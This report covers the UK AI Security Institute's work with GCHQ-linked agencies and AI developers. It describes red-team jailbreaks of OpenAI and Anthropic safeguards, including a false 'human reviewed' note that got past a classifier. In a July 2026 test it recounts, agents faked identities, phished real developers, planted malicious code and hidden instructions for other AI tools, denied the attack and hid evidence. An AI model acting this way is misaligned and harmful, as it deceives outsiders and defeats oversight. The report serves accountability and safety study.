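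GC3's most surprising conclusion was that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. GC3 wrote that AISI's research had shown many frontier and near-frontier models to be about equally good at scanning code when they have the right tools and instructions, and that the pilot supported this. But in AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the best models were far ahead of others only slightly older. Both results could be right, because reading code for flaws may be easier than exploiting them. The pilot lacked controls and the teams chose their own methods, so it is weak evidence either way. If GC3 is right, criminals with cheap open models could search the government's public code almost as well as the government can.

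The pilots provide little evidence of how well a model attacks. Finding a flaw is an early step, and an attacker also has to reach it, exploit it, move further into the network and avoid being noticed. The departments whose code the teams read cooperated with them, and no opponent changed tactics to defeat them. AISI's ranges test some of those later steps, although they have not yet had human defenders either.

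The number of flaws repaired is also poor evidence that a department would withstand a real attack. In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions led officials to take systems offline. Chapman reported signs that the attackers may have used AI, and said the prime minister had ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. It is not publicly known whether the department took part in the pilots or how the attackers got in.

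### How the NCSC and AISI divided the work

AISI runs its own cyber tests, with advice from the NCSC. In the first pilot, the NCSC, through GC3, helped to lead, while AISI contributed specialists and research on how to use the models. This division is sensible because the NCSC already helps departments with their security and AISI knows more about the models. The departments checked the findings and made the repairs. After the trial on its own cloud systems, AISI referred other organisations to the NCSC's list of ten questions to ask before using AI to find vulnerabilities.

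Neither Dstl nor any part of GCHQ other than the NCSC appears in the published accounts of the pilots. Scanning public code requires no secret knowledge. GCHQ's intelligence would be more useful for detecting advanced threats, because defenders can find skilled intruders more easily if they know their habits. However, nothing Narayan said shows that GCHQ supplied any intelligence.

AISI's research clearly influenced the pilots, but there is no public sign that the pilots have influenced AISI's research, such as an AISI test that uses a flaw from the pilots or deducts marks for false alarms. GC3 said that AISI and the NCSC would stay involved and would try to close the gap between benchmarks and "a real reduction in risk", which is still an aim. AISI was building Zero Energy around the time the case study came out, and the NCSC reviewed the design, so staff could have passed on lessons informally.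 The GitHub flaw would make a good test task because it is realistic and a computer could check whether the model had exploited it. AISI would have to change the details first, since the government has published the solution.

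## The terms on which developers give access, and whether any channel is classified

A government department can pay to use a released model like any other customer. AISI also tests unreleased models, sometimes with the refusals removed, which only the developer can supply. The developer's terms determine what AISI can test, and may also determine how much AISI can share with Dstl or GCHQ.

### Four kinds of protection

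AISI and a developer can keep a test private in four ways, so a private test is not necessarily classified.

A confidentiality agreement protects the developer by barring AISI from revealing an unreleased model or what AISI learns about it. With special access, the developer gives only a few testers something its customers never get, such as a model that does not refuse requests. AISI can also withhold its questions, marking schemes or risk models from the developer. It might do this because an attacker could use them, or because the developer could train the model on them. Testers can also run the model on a classified system, which the government has formally approved to hold SECRET or TOP SECRET material. Only people with the right clearance can use such a system.

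An AISI researcher could sign a confidentiality agreement, use a model that doesn't refuse requests and hide the questions from its developer, all on an ordinary office network. These arrangements therefore don't show that a system is classified. Cutting a test off from the internet, as AISI did with Zero Energy, doesn't make it classified either.

### What the published agreements promise

In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda of understanding (statements of intent) with three developers. The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which ministers published on the day they renamed AISI. In it, the two sides agreed to continue their research through AISI into AI capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is more tentative, listing things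 the partnership "may include", among them a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

The most specific promise is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in December. In this 36-month memorandum, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The signatories did not define the phrase, which could mean access before release or generous use of models already on sale.

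All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and they mostly cover other subjects, such as public services and scientific research. None names Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC. OpenAI's memorandum mentions defence and security only as areas where the government might use AI. Google DeepMind's includes a plan to explore AI for national cyber resilience, which is the NCSC's field, but does not specify which part of government would do this.

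None of the memoranda sets out confidentiality terms for unreleased models. The Google DeepMind memorandum's clause on shared data covers only privacy law and personal data. Any confidentiality terms must therefore be in other documents, and there are signs that these exist. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and the one with Google DeepMind covers both existing and future agreements. Anthropic has also referred to separate agreements with AISI and with CAISI, its US counterpart. Companies probably require a promise of secrecy before handing over an unreleased model, but this is an inference.

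The missing terms could affect who in the agencies can see a company's results. A confidentiality agreement might let AISI share the results with anyone in government who needs them, or only with named officials. If only named officials can see them, a Dstl scientist might have to join the agreement before seeing a score.

### What AISI receives in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic published the fullest accounts of special access on 12 September 2025, when each described its work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that were not public.

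OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, starting in May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" models, which have some of their guardrails removed, and prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released. It let AISI read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations for danger. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

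AISI attacked a prototype in repeated rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it after each one. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to its findings. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities were mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find attacks that beat the whole system, but it set off so many warnings while developing them that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

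Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work, mostly on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. Anthropic provided models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also showed testers the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close.

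The testers got past an early classifier simply by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. A more serious attack, a universal jailbreak, disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing that one flaw. Anthropic credited AISI and CAISI jointly, so its account does not show which of them found each weakness.

In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave a shorter account of tests before that model's release. The table compares the three.

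| | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tester | AISI | AISI | AISI |
| Time | May to August 2025, and continuing | About a year to September 2025, and continuing | Before release in April 2026; length not given |
| Versions | Helpful-only models and safeguard prototypes | Models from unprotected to fully safeguarded | One representing the launch model, one with fewer cyber refusals |
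| Documents and data | Internal policy on biological misuse; reasoning of monitoring models | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, content policies, classifier scores | A set of malicious cyber queries |
| What the developer got back | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Several universal jailbreaks and advice on risk methods, jointly with CAISI | Cyber test results and a universal jailbreak |
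| Dstl, GCHQ or NCSC named | No | No | No |

The companies had an interest in presenting this as a success, but their accounts are specific, include some embarrassing failures, and agree with AISI's.

Anthropic came closest to mentioning the agencies when it wrote that governments bring expertise in areas "like cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, and threat modeling". That would fit advice from GCHQ, but Anthropic was writing about the US and UK governments together, and AISI has its own staff with such experience. OpenAI described the UK team simply as AISI people with skills in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity.

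OpenAI's account also shows that Dstl's advice might have been useful in defining misuse. AISI tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", and OpenAI gave it the internal guidance. If that definition had left out a step that worried Dstl's scientists, AISI could have found every flaw in the safeguards without learning whether the model would help with that step. OpenAI did not report whether AISI suggested changes to the definition.

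Google DeepMind has published less about what it hands over. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that AISI had tested the company's most capable models since November 2023. They promised to share models, data and ideas for new joint research on monitoring models' reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy. The agencies' secret knowledge has little bearing on any of these topics.

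### The GPT-5.5 fix that AISI could not verify

AISI can find a flaw before a model's release and still not know whether the developer has fixed it. This happened with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

AISI's specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that beat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and it also worked in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from telling whether the final safeguards worked.

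The fault may not have affected the public. OpenAI's system card, the more direct source, places the problem in "the version provided" to AISI, which suggests only that the testers had the wrong setup. The Decoder placed it in the "deployed version", which would mean that customers were using a misconfigured product.

OpenAI had some other evidence that its safeguards worked. It reported that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that separate teams of outside testers had found and verified. However, AISI's jailbreak was not among the attacks that OpenAI described as blocked, and blocking a known attack is easier than stopping a new version of it. A thorough check would have required AISI to run its original jailbreak on the correct configuration and then spend more time trying to adapt it.

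OpenAI published the system card on 23 April and updated it the next day to add more about safeguards for software developers who build on the model. The updated card still described the fix as unverified, and OpenAI said only that it "remains committed" to working with AISI on safeguards. AISI could not insist on a working version before launch, because OpenAI alone decided when the model was ready.

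The GPT-5.5 case is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's September 2025 account, in which AISI tested safeguards in repeated rounds. That method depends on the developer sending the right version each time and leaving enough time for another attempt. With GPT-5.5, AISI found the flaw but could not complete the last round.

### Test content withheld from the developer

AISI keeps its test questions private, but it may not succeed in hiding them from developers. When a model runs on its developer's computers, every question passes through those computers. AISI could ask the company not to record or read the questions, or it could run a copy of the model on government computers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described either arrangement in its account of working with AISI.

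In the GPT-5.5 safeguards test, OpenAI wrote the malicious queries, so AISI had none to keep secret from the company. AISI used its own tasks to measure the model's cyber abilities. The system card reports the scores and describes one simulated network in general terms, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had seen the tasks.

Withholding test content matters most for questions based on the agencies' knowledge. Even under a confidentiality agreement, a Dstl secret about nerve agents or a software flaw known only to GCHQ would not be safe on a company's server.

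### Classified systems

The three memoranda, the developers' accounts of their work with AISI and the passages on UK tests in the GPT-5.5 system card do not mention testing on a classified system in the UK. The nearest thing to evidence is AISI's July 2026 advert for a chemical and biological programme manager, which mentions classified computers. However, the team might need them only to read Dstl's reports, and the wording suggests that access was not yet settled.

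The special access that OpenAI and Anthropic described would also have been awkward to provide on a classified system. OpenAI's engineers kept changing the configuration, and Anthropic's testers watched live scores from its classifiers, which suggests that the models stayed on the companies' own systems or were connected to them. Classified networks are usually kept apart from such systems, and the companies' engineers would have needed clearance to work on a classified network. This testing was probably unclassified, though AISI or an agency could have run other tests in secret.

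By contrast, Anthropic told Wired in 2025 that it had put a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment in the United States so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, could test it for nuclear risks. The partnership also produced a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic has used the filter on real conversations with Claude.

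The American case shows that a developer and a government can arrange such testing and later talk about it, but not that Britain has done so. Because a copy of a frontier model is extremely valuable, an American company may be more willing to put one on its own government's computers than on a foreign government's.

### How Washington interrupted AISI's access

For most of AISI's existence, the US government had helped it get access. The two countries' institutes agreed in 2024 to share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. At the end of that year they tested OpenAI's o1 together, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. Both institutes also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, using the same two kinds of version.

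The US government began to take more control over access to frontier models in the summer of 2026. In June it temporarily banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of the CNBC article).

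Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a group of approved American organisations but did not give it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing one of its models before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would now review frontier models.

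On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

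A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason makes some sense, because if a new model can find flaws in government networks, the government will want to repair them before more people can use it. But giving a model to a small testing team at an allied government is much less risky than releasing it to the public, and Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. The official did not suggest that AISI's links with GCHQ were a concern.

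The official also said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's record, because it had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, and GPT-5.5 before its release in April. American testers may always have gone first, with enough time left for the British to test before release. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official implied, or the White House had not enforced it.

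It is also unclear how far the companies complied with the request. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment. Neither company was known to be under a legal order to keep models from AISI, but the ban in June had shown that the US government could turn a request into an order.

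The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without running into trouble with the White House. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

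Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, since AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 from the start of September, nearly six weeks before the reversal. Access resumed for at least one company, as AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before OpenAI published the model's system card.

Officials have not explained why the US government reversed its position. Trump had met Burnham in New York on 22 September, two days before the request became public, but it is not known whether they discussed AISI. The reversal also came as the US government was taking more interest in AI safety at home. Two days earlier, its new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

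Delayed access matters most to AISI when a company is about to release a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still find problems, but AISI misses the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch. A delay also gives the agencies less warning. If a new model makes attacks easier, the NCSC would want to advise British organisations before attackers start using it.

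### Would a legal duty give better access?

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Anthropic, for example, lists AISI's evaluations on a page about its voluntary commitments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think events in September showed that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want AISI to develop work that depends less on early access, such as helping to set standards for British firms that test AI and researching how to verify claims about AI systems.

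The case for keeping access voluntary rests on how much companies have given AISI. A law could require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it would be much harder to write one that made engineers meet the testers every week, show them known weaknesses, and build special configurations overnight. OpenAI argued that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before release, and both companies gave AISI information that they would probably have been less willing to share with a body that could fine them.

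This is a good argument against replacing cooperation with inspection, but a weaker one against a legal minimum. Parliament could require companies to provide a working model and enough time to test it, and leave anything further to be agreed. Such a rule might have helped with GPT-5.5 if it had required OpenAI to let AISI check the repaired safeguards before launch. Companies might respond by giving AISI only the minimum. That is hard to know, because the published accounts come from companies that chose to cooperate.

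A British law would have done much less about the events of September. If the US government forbids a company to export a model that British law requires it to share, the company cannot obey both governments and will probably obey the US, which controls the export. Britain could refuse to let the company sell an untested model in the UK, but the company might then release it everywhere else first. AISI would still not see the model before release, and British organisations would have to defend themselves against a model they could not use. A legal duty works best when a developer is free to share a model but does not want to. The evidence from September points mainly to pressure from Washington, although Anthropic has not said publicly whether it would have given AISI Mythos 5.1 without that pressure.

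An agreement between the two governments would address that pressure more directly. It could commit the United States to letting AISI see models at the same time as CAISI, or within a fixed number of days. Testing on classified systems might make such an agreement easier to reach, because Washington could worry less about leaks. But it would probably reduce what AISI could publish.

On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that giving AISI the power to compel access would still require legislation. The plans the Cabinet Office announced in October would not give AISI that power. Ministers said they would explore stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it, which cover essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They would consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to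 protect those services from AI systems that escape human control. They had not settled the details, which they intended to work out with MPs, technical experts and the services' operators.

The October plans cover protecting organisations that attackers might target and learning from failures. They do not require developers to show AISI a model before releasing it. Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but did not announce a power to stop them.

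## The July 2026 testing incident and the security changes that followed

In July 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test sent deceptive messages to real software developers and tried to get malicious code into a real project. AISI was testing the models with some of their safeguards off. It disclosed the incident on 4 August in an incident report and a 35-page technical report, which give the most detailed public description of how its test systems worked.

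### How AISI set up the test

The exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges, working alone each time to solve a cyber security challenge. Every agent ran inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

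Nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to the technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In ten of the runs, agents took actions outside the scope of the test, which AISI calls unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
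| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The five models with no recorded misbehaviour may not be safer than the others. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would have roughly a 40% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

### What the agents did

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software to reach the people who use it. The agent searched the internet for terms related to its task, found an open-source project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It then offered the project's maintainers a change containing hidden malicious code. To win their approval, it invented people who endorsed the change and wrote to the maintainers. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's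 AI coding tools.

A stranger spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainers publicly. The agent denied the accusation, altered its earlier activity to look harmless and used another of its invented people to support the denial. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting this endorsement so that it would look independent. A maintainer refused the code.

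Agents in separate runs also found each other's traces on GitHub and began to cooperate. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how they shared login details and left instructions for one another. Because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent cases, and the table does not show that Mythos 5 would behave like this in a fifth of all such tests.

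AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which is fair if harm means stolen data or damaged systems. However, people with no part in the test received phishing emails and had to deal with the attack. When the stranger opened the code in an isolated system to examine it, the agent briefly gained access to that system. AISI thought that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases, and that human vigilance had made the difference.

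### How AISI noticed and stopped the attacks

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

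An hour is a fast response, but it is measured from the alert, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The stranger's public warning also came before AISI stopped the agent, since the agent replied to it. AISI's monitoring looked for unusual traffic in general, so an agent attacking people over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

The Record reported that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, so staff could not easily have followed the tests as they ran. AISI reviewed the messages afterwards with automated scans and expert readers.

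AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its account, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had told law enforcement about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and received no immediate reply.

### Why AISI says this was not an escape

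Testers run an agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment that can block access to both the testers' own systems and the internet. AISI had blocked access to its own systems, and no agent tried to break through that barrier. It had deliberately not blocked access to the internet, so the agents did not have to escape the sandbox to go online.

Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that it had also turned off the classifiers. AISI's distinction is accurate, but it would not reassure a developer who had received one of the phishing emails. AISI also said that it had uncovered the behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", but its controls protected only its own systems from the agents, not other people's.

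The distinction helps to identify what each organisation needed to fix. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sandbox and into working systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its own cyber tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner's setup had mistakenly connected it. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, Anthropic needed to check its partner's setup, and AISI had to reconsider a deliberate choice.

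### The causes AISI named

The task was hard, and AISI mistakenly made it harder in a number of runs by using a faulty prompt. In those runs, it appeared to the agent that the challenge could be solved only by going beyond the intended scope. Near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to use extreme methods, but they do not fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

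None of this could have happened without open internet access. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor a test as it ran. Such a system could have raised the alarm sooner or blocked the agent.

AISI already had evidence that its judgement was out of date. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, it had published its study of cheating, in which one model had tried to get into AISI's own test systems. An impossible task and open internet access had both contributed to that attempt, and AISI would name both in August among the causes of the July incident. AISI must have known about the case before it published the study, so it had more than four days to redesign its tests.

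AISI also had the necessary technology. It said it was already using fine-grained network controls, which let an agent reach only some places on the internet, in all its evaluations except those in which it asked models to behave like hackers.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was acting against real people. The evidence was mixed. It was also partly second-hand, because the excerpts AISI published came from summaries of the agent's reasoning by a smaller Anthropic model. At one point, the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue summarising a plan that involved deception.

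AISI and Anthropic published separate studies on 23 October. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of every model they analysed. When the record of an agent's work on a long task becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers cut off the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access responded to whatever the model did next.

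After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often justified its actions with bad inferences. For example, it found a file of instructions for Claude in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the idea that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They found a similar gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models in this experiment. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it suspected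 that someone was testing its behaviour.

These experiments cannot prove what happened in July, because a model may behave differently in a simulation and instructions about scope would normally come from the user rather than a summary. But they are strong evidence against relying on a written instruction to keep an agent within scope. AISI made a mistake by not giving the agents rules for using the internet, but better rules might not have prevented the attack.

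AISI said in August that it intended METR, the research non-profit, to carry out an outside review. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in the autumn that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, but AISI's list of posts up to late October does not include the review. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers the four incidents in Anthropic's own testing.

### The pause and the repairs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI said it had made all three and could resume "most evaluation activity". It described this as the end of a first phase of work.

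The first change restricted internet access. Agents previously had access by default on the cyber ranges, but staff now have to justify granting it, and AISI planned network controls to limit where an agent could go. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. The second change added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. Under the third, test designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and they carry out extra checks that the task is solvable.

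Restricting the network is probably the most reliable of the three, because it works regardless of the model's reasoning. Monitoring is less certain, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may fail to flag an action if the reasoning includes a plausible excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. The extra checks did not prevent the setup mistake in the Zero Energy tests in November, but that mistake did not give the models a route to anyone outside because there was no internet connection.

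The precaution was worthwhile because AISI had found in September that GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it would run on Zero Energy, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported in August that AISI had also searched for similar behaviour in around 40,000 transcripts of past tests, which contained close to four million messages. That is about 100 messages per transcript, compared with some 1,700 in the July runs. The difference suggests that agents now work much longer without supervision, though the old transcripts may include many short tests.

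The pause lasted about two months and overlapped with the interruption in AISI's access to new American models. Even with full access, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on those models until it finished the repairs. There is no public sign that the incident caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. In August the company said it looked forward to working with AISI on the investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its follow-up experiments.

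### What the NCSC contributed

AISI wrote that several of its teams had worked on the repairs "with support from NCSC", to strengthen security and improve how AISI makes decisions about risk during tests. By this account, the NCSC helped secure AISI itself as well as advising on the tests. AISI has not said what the support involved. It could have included reviewing the network design, trying to break into the network or advising on when a test is too dangerous to run.

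Help with decisions might have been the most valuable, because AISI had the network controls in July and chose not to use them on its cyber ranges. AISI's interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had come from GCHQ, so appointing a senior person from an agency did not guarantee that AISI would manage its tests as cautiously as the agency might have.

The NCSC's documented support came only after the incident. AISI staff noticed and contained the attacks, and in its August account AISI mentions the NCSC only as a source of advice for other organisations. The NCSC may have helped privately with the response, as it does after many cyber attacks. It may also have advised on the new range used in July, because it was consulting with AISI on harder ranges that year, but AISI has not said whether the July range was one of them. AISI does not mention Dstl, or any part of GCHQ other than the NCSC,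 in its account of the incident and the repairs.

Much of the advice an agency could give is not secret. On 12 November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test AI agents with reduced safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, giving the agent login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The NCSC could have given AISI this advice without sharing intelligence or seeing any test results.

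### Special access, secure systems and classified ones

In the July test, AISI had unusually privileged access to versions of the models that were not public. It connected them to a network that anyone could use, and the test environment did little to protect outsiders. A developer's permission to run a model without safeguards does not ensure that AISI can contain it.

Testers also have to prevent outsiders from getting in. Before the incident, the defence think tank RUSI had examined the access that developers give to outside evaluators. It found no common framework for granting or revoking that access and no standard way of managing login details, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Someone who stole a tester's login might be able to use a model with its safeguards off, and restricting agents' internet access would not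 prevent that. AISI can disable access to its strongest models within an hour, which would help if it noticed the theft.

The system AISI used in July was almost certainly not classified. Its agents could browse the open internet and post on GitHub, which would make no sense on a network approved for SECRET material. AISI treated the records as confidential, not as state secrets. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions. It then shared transcripts with METR.

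AISI or one of the agencies could still have a separate classified facility. The incident report covers AISI's ordinary research environment, and AISI would have had no reason to mention a secret system that the agents never accessed. If agents misbehaved on such a system, officials might not be allowed to disclose it.

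## Who is told the results, and what the public can check

AISI chose to tell the public about the July incident, a week after it had stopped the attacks. No law requires it to publish anything about its tests. The developer, ministers, allied governments and organisations at risk of attack may learn things from a test that are never made public.

### AISI's rules for publishing

Under the policy it set out in February 2024, AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, and it withholds information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

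Withholding proprietary information mostly protects developers. Information related to national security would include anything from GCHQ and much of what Dstl knows about weapons. AISI did not define "sensitive", which could cover almost anything. It also did not explain who selects the results or whether a developer or an agency can veto one.

Because AISI publishes only selected results, outsiders can't tell why it has published nothing about, for example, a model's biological abilities. It may not have tested them, it may have found nothing new, or it may have found something too dangerous to describe. The published results could also overstate the danger if AISI picks its most dramatic findings to get attention, or understate it if security officials hold back the worst ones.

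In the 2023 founding document, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" but also argued that national security tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. It did not explain how the public could hold anyone to account for tests that rely on such knowledge.

### The five audiences

| Audience | What it receives | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Scores, reports of weaknesses, advice on fixing them | Whether AISI keeps back conclusions that rest on secret information |
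| Ministers and national security partners | Briefings and research findings | Which results they see, how soon, and what the agencies say in reply |
| Allied governments | Research findings and, for the United States, joint tests | Whether British agencies' assessments go with them |
| Organisations at risk | NCSC advice and letters from ministers and regulators | How much a particular test changed the advice |
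| The public | Selected results, summary reports and incident accounts | What AISI leaves out |

The developer usually gets the most technical detail but does not have to act on it. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* records a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026 in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that the company had released the model "regardless". The minister replied that AISI had tested both before launch. Anthropic may have fixed some or all of the weaknesses first. AISI and Anthropic presumably knew whether it had, but the public had no way to find out.

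The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its reports to governments "state awareness". It concentrates on the rest of the UK government, the US government and "national security partners", and deals more broadly with the international network of AI institutes and with other countries. In November 2026, Burnham said he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

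### How the Mythos Preview result travelled

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the easiest case in which to follow how a result gets from the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the organisations at risk. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It advised organisations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, and referred them to the NCSC, including its Cyber Essentials scheme, which helps guard against common attacks. It also pointed to the article on AI for defenders that it had written with the NCSC in March.

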